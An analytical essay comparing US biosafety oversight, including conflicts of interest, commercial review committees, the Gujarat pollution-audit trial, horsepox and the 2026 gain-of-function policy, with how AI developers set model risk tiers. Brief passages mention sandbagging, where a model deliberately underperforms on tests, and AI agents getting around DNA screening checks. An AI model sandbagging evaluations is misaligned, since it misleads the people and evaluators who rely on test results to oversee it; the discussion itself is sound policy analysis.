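The department's reviewers could consider only what a funder sent them, and the funder didn't have to take their advice. Funding agencies were supposed to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but the rules didn't define the phrase. One expert told GAO that it could mean either more likely than not or certain. Under either reading, a funder could decide not to refer an experiment with a 30% chance of producing such a pathogen.

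Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) acknowledged that a clearer standard would help. Officials at NIH, the agency with the most projects at stake, told GAO that the existing standard was well defined and adequate. Yet NIAID, an NIH institute, had written its own guidance on when to refer a project, telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion."

There may have been little else to refer, since the rules excluded natural pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine production, and few experiments are designed to make a pandemic virus worse. But outsiders couldn't check this, because HHS didn't reveal who the department's reviewers were or how they applied their criteria. HHS officials said staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the reviewers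 for conflicts of interest.

GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and publish more about the reviewers' expertise and methods. GAO reported that HHS had done neither as of December 2025.

### Committees for hire

A clinic that tests a gene therapy may need a biosafety committee but lack the staff to form one. It can pay a company to run the committee instead. Gene therapies and mRNA vaccines have made this a growing business, and by 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 committees, according to Undark.

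One of them, Clinical Biosafety Services, opened in 2017 with one client and had more than 500 committees about five years later. Clients paid around $6,000 a year, and the company paid committee members about $150 per meeting. Another, Advarra, used a core group of experts who each served on hundreds of committees, and added local community members from a network covering every major US city. It aimed to review proposals within six business days. Today, Advarra's *IBC services* advertises committees for more than 1,500 research sites and reviews in 10 days or less.

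Critics worry that these companies have a reason to rubber-stamp proposals, because one that often rejected them could lose customers. Clients can choose between companies. NIH's official register, *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, lists some of a Utah research company's clinics under Advarra and another under a competitor, WCG Clinical. Nothing in the register suggests that the research company was looking for lenient reviewers, but it could presumably move its business.

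Daniel Eisenman of Advarra told Undark that compensation doesn't depend on what a committee decides, and that rubber-stamping would hurt the company's reputation and make its reviews less valuable. Separating pay from decisions protects individual reviewers from pressure, but the company still needs clients to renew. Concern for its reputation discourages rubber-stamping only to the extent that clients value careful review, and some may mainly want to satisfy NIH quickly.

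The size of a commercial review company may protect its independence better than its reputation does. If it ran 500 committees at $6,000 each, it would earn $3 million a year, and losing one clinic would cost it 0.2% of that. A university committee may find it harder to refuse a colleague than a commercial committee does to refuse a small clinic. A drug company that runs trials at 50 sites would be harder to refuse, because it could take away a tenth of the review company's income.

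David Gillum, a former president of the main US association for biosafety professionals, doubted that commercial committees really represent the institution and the community. Companies had asked him to serve as a community member even though he is a prominent biosafety expert. He still thought the committees were meeting NIH's requirements. Nobody appears to have compared how often commercial and university committees reject or tighten similar projects. That comparison would be the best test of whether commercial committees act as rubber stamps.

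NIH is considering the role of these companies as it rewrites its biosafety rules. The NIH Office of Science Policy's *NIH Biosafety Modernization Initiative Engagement Summary* (2026) records a February meeting where Advarra's staff gave their views on committee review of gene therapy trials. NIH also held six regional listening sessions, so Advarra wasn't its only source of advice.

### Should someone other than the funder decide?

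People have objected to NIH both funding and regulating research since it first wrote the rules. At a public hearing in 1976, David Clem, a city councilman in Cambridge, Massachusetts, complained that an agency with "a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research" was also supposed to regulate it. Congress had accepted a similar argument about nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave its regulatory duties to a new agency.

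Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist, argues against leaving oversight to either NIH or the universities. He told Undark that the system has a "built-in conflict of interest" because the institution that will carry out a project is also responsible for judging it. Ebright wants binding regulations, with monitoring and enforcement by an independent federal agency. Gillum thought many biosafety professionals would agree that NIH perhaps shouldn't police research it conducts itself.

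House Republican staff similarly proposed in June 2024 to move the final decision on gain-of-function research from NIH to a "wholly independent" body that would publish reports of its decisions, according to ASCP's *House Republicans Pushing To Crack Down On “Gain-Of-Function” Research By NIH* (2024).

The Risky Research Review Act would create a board and guard against conflicts of interest arising from its members' previous jobs. Robert Redfield, a former CDC director, and Robert Moffit of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, support the bill in the Washington Examiner article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. They say the president would appoint the board's eight specialists in life sciences, national security and biosafety, and the Senate would confirm them. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2.

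NIH argues that the funder is best placed to oversee research because it already examines biomedical projects in detail and can intervene when an institution has problems. Jessica Tucker, the NIH official, told Undark that the agency's mission is to "responsibly fund research," and that oversight is part of that. A separate board would have to build up expertise that NIH already has, probably by hiring people who had worked for NIH or received its grants. Strict rules about previous employment would make such people harder to recruit.

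A separate board could also be too cautious, because it would be blamed if an experiment it approved caused an outbreak, but few people would notice a treatment that scientists never developed because the board said no. NIH has pointed out that avoiding risky research on pandemic pathogens could leave the country less prepared for the next pandemic.

NIH's argument would be stronger if it made more use of its closeness to the research. It doesn't audit committees, and it took almost two years to ask for EcoHealth's report. But a new board wouldn't necessarily do better. The special reviewers at HHS were outside NIH, but that made little difference because NIH decided which projects they saw. Under the Senate bill, too, an agency would be the first to assess a project that turned out to be riskier than expected, and would notify the board if it judged the risk high. Any independent reviewer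 needs a way to find cases that the funder hasn't sent it.

GAO says an overseer should be "structurally distinct and separate" from whatever it oversees. The White House was less strict in its guidance on pandemic pathogens, suggesting that the review go to an office that doesn't report to the head of the agency component proposing to fund the research. This is quicker and cheaper than creating a new board, and it would keep NIAID's leaders from supervising the people who review NIAID's grants, though everyone involved would still work for the same department.

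### What the 2026 rules change

The strictest conflict-of-interest rule in the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research applies to individual reviewers. A university must ensure that members of its institutional review entity have no conflicts of interest with the research they review. The 2014 dual-use policy already required members to step aside if they were involved in a project or had a direct financial interest in it. The new wording could also cover a close collaborator or a rival, but the 2026 policy doesn't define a conflict of interest, so universities may interpret the term differently.

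The policy also lets investigators help review their own work. The investigator and the IRE together write the assessment of risks and benefits and the plan for limiting the risks. This is practical because the investigator knows the experiment best, but it means that someone who can't sit on the panel helps write the main document the national reviewers read.

The university still appoints the institutional review entity (IRE) and benefits from the grant, so it has a financial reason to approve the research. However, it also has a financial reason to be careful, because a violation can now cost it up to five years of federal life-science funding.

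The national panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts. The policy doesn't specify whether the names will be public, and HHS kept the names of the old departmental group's members private. The policy also doesn't specify whether a job at a funding agency counts as a conflict, although some members will be government officials.

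The panel's power to audit researchers' signed denials does more to address the funder's own conflict of interest. If the panel uses this power, a funder will find it harder to withhold a doubtful project from the panel. The White House science office can also check whether agencies apply the policy consistently.

### Conflicts of interest in rating AI models

An AI developer that sets its own model's risk tier has the same conflict of interest as a university, but usually more money at stake. A rejected experiment costs a university one grant among many, while a delayed model can cost a developer much of its expected revenue. Recusal wouldn't help much, because nearly everyone senior enough to decide works for the company, and many own shares in it. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but they usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

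Outside evaluators have less reason to favor the developer, but they can't work without its cooperation. The developer decides which version of the model they test, for how long, and often what they can publish. An evaluator that embarrasses the developer may not get early access to its next model.

Many evaluators also depend on payment from the developers whose models they test. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A commercial biosafety firm with hundreds of clients can risk upsetting one of them, but an evaluator that specializes in the most advanced AI models has few possible customers, because only a handful of companies build them.

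The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the most powerful models to use qualified independent evaluators. One exception covers developers that start looking early and can't find any. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that didn't want outside testing would have little reason to help increase their number.

The auditors under the White House Accord will have a more direct conflict, because each company hires its own auditor. As of early December 2026, no public rule covered who qualifies as an auditor, how long an auditor can serve, whether it can sell the company other services, or whether the company can dismiss it over an unwelcome finding. Each company could settle these questions in its contract, but the public might never see the terms.

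If the US government took over tier decisions, it could face the conflict of interest that critics see at NIH, because it wants American AI companies to succeed and uses their products. An agency whose job is to promote the AI industry would therefore be a poor choice to rate the industry's models.

### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator approved the changes under study and had members on the research team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

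Starting in 1996, Gujarat required a yearly audit of its most polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The system had several of the safeguards that people now suggest for AI auditing. Auditors needed certification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

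These safeguards had largely failed. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often less than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors presumably made up at least part of their data. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under this system reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%.

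The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region, half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four changes:

1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central fund at a fixed rate, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A separate technical team made unannounced visits to repeat some of the auditor's measurements. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
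4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

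When the researchers measured pollution at all the plants about six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped, but they didn't randomize that part. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

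An AI version of the Gujarat system might look like this:

| Change in Gujarat | AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | An outside body picks from a list of approved auditors | Few people are qualified, and many have worked for a developer |
| Fixed fees from a central fund | Developers pay into a shared fund | Someone has to decide how much a thorough audit costs |
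| Surprise repeat measurements | A second team reruns some of the auditor's tests | The team needs the same model, tools and settings |
| Pay linked to accuracy | Auditors earn more if the second team gets the same results | It rewards accurate measurement but not good judgment about the tier |

It would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit than to repeat a fifth of the audits. If each of the six companies in the accord had one audit a year, with a 20% chance of a repeat, there would be a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none would be repeated in a given year. Repeating some tests in every audit would also make it harder for a company to guess which results would be checked again.

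Measuring pollution is simpler than rating an AI model. A second team with the right equipment can find out whether a plant is over the legal limit. A second team can also check whether an AI auditor reported its test scores correctly, but two honest auditors with identical scores could still disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Independent auditors are less likely to skew the results in the company's favor, but their independence doesn't make the thresholds any clearer.

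Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could fine or close a plant, which is probably why more honest reports led to less pollution. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board reviews compliance. Assigning auditors at random would make their reports more trustworthy, but companies might not change what they do unless the reports also go to someone who can require stronger safeguards.

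## What happens when a case is new or the evidence cannot settle its tier?

Even an honest, independent reviewer needs a rule to apply, and the existing rules may not fit a new virus or AI model. Biologists have long relied on lists of dangerous agents, which are predictable but miss anything that isn't on them. A general criterion can cover new cases, but people interpret it differently. When the evidence doesn't settle a tier, reviewers in both fields have often assigned a higher one temporarily, but have found it harder to decide when to remove it.

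### Horsepox, a virus that wasn't on the list

By November 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, had built a horsepox virus using DNA they bought from commercial suppliers. Horsepox doesn't infect people, and scientists believe it is extinct. But it is a close relative of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Evans and Noyce acknowledged that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce variola.

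In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) report that they obtained every approval their university required for the project and a legal review of the relevant legislation. They told WHO about their plans, and at their request four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper. Canada's pathogen law covers synthesized agents as well as natural ones, and the university had already given the regulator a plan for managing dual-use risks.

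*Risky Business*, a report from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives three separate reasons the US dual-use rules would not have covered the project: the private company Tonix Pharmaceuticals funded it, the work took place abroad, and horsepox wasn't among the 15 listed agents. The last reason alone would have excluded the project even if a federally funded laboratory in the United States had done the work.

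Variola itself was on that list, and re-creating an extinct pathogen was one of the seven kinds of experiment the rules covered. But the rules didn't provide for a harmless virus whose construction would show people how to make a deadly one.

Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, checked which other US rules would have applied to the same experiment at an American university. The biosafety committee would probably have reviewed it, because NIH's guidelines cover synthetic DNA. But it would mainly have considered whether someone might catch the virus by accident, which wasn't what worried security experts. A DNA supplier might also have questioned the order, because horsepox and variola genes are so similar, but only if it followed the government's voluntary screening guidance.

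*PLOS ONE* published the horsepox work in January 2018, after its publisher's dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, called that judgment "woefully insufficient" in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). The stated benefit was a possibly safer smallpox vaccine, but in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018), Koblentz found that the scientific case for that vaccine was weak and that the business case was even weaker.

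How much the paper helped a would-be attacker depends on how hard the method is to copy, and specialists disagree about that. Noyce and Evans replied to critics that the work takes advanced training, inside knowledge and uncommon facilities, and Berger and colleagues broadly agreed. But a 2026 review, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describes the method as one that many molecular biologists could carry out. A committee that only checks whether a virus is on a list does not assess how hard the method is to copy.

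By the time the committee at PLOS considered the risks, the virus existed and Evans had already described the achievement to a WHO committee. The PLOS committee could still decide whether to publish the details, but it was too late to decide whether the team should do the experiment. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, which the Johns Hopkins biosafety expert Gigi Gronvall co-wrote, recommends weighing dual-use risks and benefits at the outset and says that projects shouldn't be rejected automatically when they are identified as dual-use.

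A criterion can also cover too much, even when it contains an exact number. In 2004 Congress made unauthorized work with variola a crime, and defined variola to include any derivative with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Berger and colleagues report that the definition alarmed scientists who studied other poxviruses, because most of those viruses are more than 85% similar to variola. Some feared prosecution for ordinary research.

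### A provisional answer for the COVID virus

In January 2020, laboratories had to start handling a virus that was not on any list. Chinese scientists had published its genome, but nobody knew how often it killed people or how easily it spread. There was no vaccine or proven treatment.

WHO issued interim biosafety guidance on February 12, about a month later. It allowed laboratories to run diagnostic tests on patient samples at the equivalent of biosafety level 2, provided each sample was first handled in a biosafety cabinet. Growing the virus required the equivalent of level 3. CDC recommended much the same division in the United States.

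WHO could draw this line without knowing exactly how dangerous the virus was. A diagnostic test doesn't multiply the virus, and an early step in most tests destroys it. Culture produces far more virus than a patient sample contains, often in a form that can become airborne. Reviewers could also go by a close relative, the SARS virus, which was already in risk group 3 and had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

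The division also limited how much safety precautions restricted testing. If WHO had required level 3 for everything, most hospitals couldn't have tested their own patients, because few have a level 3 laboratory. Putting everything at level 2 would have exposed the people growing the virus to a danger nobody had measured.

The European Union formally classified the virus in June 2020, after laboratories across Europe had been testing patients for months. It put the virus in risk group 3, while still allowing diagnostic work at level 2.

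It is hard to prove that the levels were right, because once COVID was widespread, an infected laboratory worker could have caught it elsewhere. One of the few clear cases came from Taiwan in late 2021, when a researcher caught the virus in a level 3 laboratory. Officials could trace the infection because hardly anyone else on the island had COVID. So level 3 didn't prevent every accident, and the number of accidents at level 2 is unknown. But the provisional tiers let testing go ahead while most culture work stayed in stronger containment.

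Under NIH's 2026 draft biosafety policy, work on a new virus like this would need NIH's approval as well as the local committee's. A slow NIH review during an outbreak would delay the work at every university at once.

### The US move from a list to criteria

The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach." Its test is whether work on any biological agent could produce one of seven outcomes and whether serious harm to society could follow.

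The horsepox experiment would meet the first half of the new definition, because re-creating an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes. Whether it would meet the second half is less clear, because horsepox doesn't make people sick. But the U.S. Government policy's definition of serious consequences "could include an information hazard," meaning knowledge that helps someone do harm. One reviewer might therefore count the help the work gives someone trying to make smallpox, while another might consider only the horsepox virus. Either way, the ban would not have applied to Evans and Noyce, who worked in Canada with company funding.

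The policy also covers mirror organisms, but only in a footnote to the first outcome (making an agent more harmful). A mirror organism would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made a mirror organism, so a list of existing pathogens couldn't include one. With the footnote, reviewers don't have to argue about whether the general wording applies, and more examples like this would make the rest of the policy easier to use.

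A project's tier depends largely on how likely an outcome is, but the policy gives no numbers for its thresholds. Research has the "potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood." If the work carries a "substantial risk" of the outcome, it is DGOF research and can't receive federal money. Suppose experts think a hybrid flu virus has a 5% chance of infecting new hosts, which could cause serious harm. One university might call that chance non-trivial and send the project to the national panel, while another might call it highly unlikely and approve the project in the usual way. If the chance were 30%, reviewers could disagree about whether the government may fund the project at all.

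The government took this test from its May 2024 policy, which defined "reasonably anticipated" in nearly the same words. The 2017 rules had left that phrase undefined, so the 2024 policy made the likelihood test clearer before the 2026 policy extended it to any biological agent.

The test also depends on broad agreement among relevant experts, but the specialists in Greene and colleagues' study disagreed widely about how much research could meet an earlier federal definition. The people who know most about an experiment also often do similar work.

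### Objections to the new definitions

Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told *Science* that the 2026 policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive. He had been more positive about earlier rules. He gave the May 2024 policy an A minus, telling Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" than earlier guidance. A year later he cautiously supported the executive order that led to the present policy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

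Gronvall objects that scientists can't always predict what an experiment will produce. This objection applies to any rule based on expected results. A list avoids the problem because researchers know which virus they are working with. Under the new policy, investigators must forecast their results, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognize and report an unexpected one.

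ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objects to the combination of broad definitions and high penalties, and calls the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written." Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

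A broad definition can also cover low-risk research. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research objected to NIH's suspensions in 2025 because some of the projects involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran argued that existing safeguards already support safe science and asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The horsepox work partly answers her question, because US rules would not have required a dual-use review of it even if NIH had funded it.

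The government's case rests on three principles that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya set out in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). They are that some research is too risky to do, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they assess those risks. In the NIH statement *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) also urged scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, "whether or not it meets a high-risk classification."

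The second principle is the best argument for criteria. A list lets researchers stop thinking about misuse once they see that a virus isn't on it. But the principle doesn't require vague wording, and the government could have kept the old list as a set of cases that always need review, then added criteria for everything else. The 2024 policy combined the two roughly this way. The new national panel could restore some predictability if its annual reports describe the projects it reviewed in enough detail for universities to use them as precedents.

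### AI tiers assigned without proof

AI developers have never had a list to consult, so they have relied on criteria. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both faced cases that their criteria couldn't settle.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as the first model with the company's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, though it hadn't concluded that the model could do so. It did rule out the need for the next level up.

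One piece of evidence was a small trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic estimated that a gain of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and a gain of 5 times added significant risk. The result was just inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic raised the tier anyway. A written plan is far easier to produce than a weapon, so even a much larger gain wouldn't have proved that the model had crossed the threshold.

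In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. On July 17 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and use a computer on a person's behalf, and treated it as High. It did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model on August 7. In both cases OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it could not rule it out. It added automated monitors to check the models' answers for dangerous biological content, and it could ban users who sought such content.

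These decisions resemble the early COVID guidance because the companies acted before they had an answer, and their precautions did not affect most uses. A student could still ask Claude about cell biology, for example. The safeguards were also ready, or nearly ready, which made caution much easier than if either company had needed another year to build them.

The biological ratings have stayed provisional for a long time. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to the larger models it released afterward, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI kept treating GPT-5's main successors as High. Anthropic did release a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2 in October 2025. But in April 2026, nearly a year after Opus 4 came out, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed the lower biological threshold.

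OpenAI settled its most serious provisional rating, Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, in less than four weeks. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but they can't safely or legally test whether a novice with a chatbot would succeed in making a real biological weapon.

Anthropic was less cautious about its higher biological threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed it, even though the model met the threshold's literal wording. A company that errs on the side of caution only when it can manage the next set of safeguards will tend to stop at the tier it has already prepared for.

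### Should developers choose the tests in advance?

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set one passing score in advance, for tasks related to a model surviving and copying itself. Since October 2024, the policy has described the worrying capabilities in words and left Anthropic's staff to decide which tests and results show that a model has them.

Tests go out of date, which is one reason for this flexibility. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes a useful assistant from a dangerous one. A model may also recognize a test it has seen in training, or do much better when given new tools. A fixed pass mark can also be too lenient. If Anthropic had bound itself to the 2.8-fold limit in the weapons-planning trial, Opus 4 would have passed and stayed in the lower tier.

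A company can look at the results and then choose the tests, or the interpretation, that allows a release. Medical researchers face the same temptation, so they register the main outcome of a drug trial before it starts. Anterola and colleagues warn that if outsiders can't audit a threshold, a company with loose standards can claim to be as safe as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to loosen theirs.

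Developers could get most of the benefit of both approaches by committing to a list of tests for each model shortly before running them. They could publish the list, or give it to an outside evaluator if publication would help people train models to pass. Staff could still depart from a result, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but would have to explain why. A company might reasonably require less justification for moving a model to a higher risk tier than to a lower one.

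### Adding and dropping kinds of risk

A developer also has to decide which dangers get tiers. Under its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and a combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the April 2025 version, it tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

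OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats and long-range autonomy to a second list of risks that it would study but that didn't yet have full thresholds. The list also includes sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning.

OpenAI applied its own criteria to decide which risks to track. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria keep the framework focused on catastrophes, but they may exclude a danger that nobody can measure yet, however serious it is. In biosafety, a new virus would still get a level even if there were no reliable test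 for it.

Companies can read the same evidence differently, as they did with persuasion. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion, higher than in any other category. OpenAI later dropped the category, and five months after that Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. A model that was unusually good at manipulating people could therefore reach a threshold at Google DeepMind but have no tier for that ability at OpenAI.

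When the US government drops an agent from its select agent list, it must publish a proposal and take comments. But an AI developer can drop a category of risk from its policy by publishing a new version, as Anthropic did with cyberattacks in February 2026.

### Who can lower a tier

A US biosafety committee currently needs NIH's approval to lower containment for a project, though the draft policy would relax this rule for many agents. NIH can also lower requirements for everyone when the evidence changes. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, tested one of the main fears about recombinant DNA by putting genes from a mouse virus into harmless *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected. After this and other reassuring results, NIH reduced containment for most work with such bacteria. Critics objected that one virus couldn't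 represent all the others, but the experiment could have confirmed the specific fear it tested.

NIH now plans to move its risk group lists from the rules to supplementary materials. It could then presumably change a virus's risk group without rewriting the policy, which would be useful when a new vaccine arrives. But it might also make such changes with less public notice.

The select agent rules have a more formal process. Anyone can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain from the list by submitting scientific evidence that it doesn't pose a severe threat. For example, the Sterne vaccine strain of anthrax is excluded. The exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's ability to cause serious disease.

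At the leading AI companies, the people who set a tier can usually lower it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 if further work showed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs outside permission to lower a tier, whereas in the EU only the Commission or a court can lift a systemic-risk designation.

Good evidence for lowering a biological tier is slow to gather. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to some of those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. This suggests that AI models at the time helped novices less in the laboratory than the models' test scores implied. But so few people in either group finished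 that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

The results came out in early 2026, after the companies had released stronger models. A weakened anthrax strain stays much the same from year to year, so evidence about it stays useful. An AI developer that waited for a trial like this would usually be lowering the tier of a model it was about to replace, and the finding wouldn't automatically apply to the next one. The same model can also become more capable when the developer connects it to new tools, so a lower tier should lapse after a major upgrade, just as a weakened strain loses its exclusion when someone restores its virulence.

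A developer can also avoid a higher tier by changing the rule instead of gathering evidence. For example, Anthropic narrowed its higher biological threshold between April and July 2026, though the new wording may describe the danger better. But a university would have to convince NIH to redefine level 3 work so that its own experiment fit in a level 2 laboratory.

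## How far does the biosafety record apply to AI?

The biosafety record is a good guide to how people behave when they classify their own work, because biologists and AI developers both rate their own projects, estimate the chance of rare harms, and seldom learn whether they were right. It is much less useful for predicting how long a classification will last, because a model has far more uses than an experiment, its developer may be unable to withdraw it, and a stronger model usually follows within months.

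### What the two fields share

In both biosafety and AI, the people who first rate the risk of the work want it to go ahead, so the evidence on conflicts of interest applies well to AI. Even outside both fields, pollution auditors in Gujarat skewed their results because of a conflict of interest, and a university or an AI developer might do the same.

Both fields also rely on expert opinion where there have been few events. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found in a November 2025 update that AI companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking a model's abilities to a level of risk. Biosafety reviewers have had the same trouble for decades and have disagreed over borderline cases, so similar disagreements are likely in AI.

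Experience is slow to reveal that a committee has set the wrong risk level. Suppose a committee believes that an experiment has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each year, but the true figure is 1%. The laboratory still has an 82% chance of going 20 years without an accident (0.99²⁰), compared with 98% if the committee was right. Twenty years without an accident are therefore only weak evidence that the committee chose the right level, and few AI models stay in use for close to that long.

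Developers have one source of feedback that most laboratories lack. If a model runs on the company's own servers, staff can record what users ask and count how often the filters fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of AI in biology by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), points out that such records help only if someone examines them. The records also reveal attempted misuse better than successful misuse, which happens elsewhere.

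### Where the comparison weakens

One of the best features of biosafety is fitting the safeguards to the procedure, as American laboratories do with HIV. This is harder for AI developers, because a biosafety committee reviews a plan that specifies the people, the work and the virus, whereas a developer rates a model that millions of people may use for purposes nobody has listed. A developer can partly do this by dividing its users, for instance by letting vetted virologists ask questions that it blocks for everyone else.

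The appropriate tier also depends on the tools a user connects to a model. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, getting around DNA suppliers' checks, and automating laboratory work. In three of the experiments, an OpenAI model wrote code that a laboratory robot used to assemble the intended DNA. A developer that tests a model without such tools could assign it a tier too low for the way people will use it.

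Evaluators can test a finished AI model before anyone chooses its tier and again afterward, whereas a committee reviewing a planned experiment has to predict what a virus that doesn't exist yet will do. Gronvall's objection to the July 2026 policy, that scientists can't always foresee their results, is therefore weaker when applied to AI. Repeated tests could also settle some disputes that biosafety reviewers have to leave to judgment, although a model may perform below its ability when tested.

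However, the tests that are easiest to repeat may not measure the danger itself. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. But in the laboratory trial of 153 novices, AI made no significant difference to how many finished. Two honest evaluators could assign different tiers because one gave more weight to the computer tasks and the other to the laboratory trial.

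The companies that build the most advanced AI models would be easier to audit than biosafety committees because there are far fewer of them. The United States has more than a thousand biosafety committees, and NIH doesn't audit them, so a committee that never met could go unnoticed for years. With only a handful of AI companies to oversee, an auditor could examine every major release and would have less excuse for missing the same failure.

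With so few developers, though, much depends on each one's choices. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls Anthropic's cautious release of its Mythos model an ad hoc success. Security teams had time to repair vulnerable systems, but only because Anthropic chose to give it to them. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable to the public, and officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. Even a badly run biosafety committee works under published rules, but these officials raised their concern through informal channels, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model.

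A small group of companies doesn't necessarily share a standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares some of the first AI safety frameworks and finds that they cover similar risks with different tiers. xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public tests, another developer sorts systems into "low risk" and "risk identified," and a third has levels of safeguards that go up to 4. Researchers can measure agreement between biosafety committees because the committees use the same four levels, but to measure agreement between AI companies, they would first have to convert the companies' tiers to a common scale.

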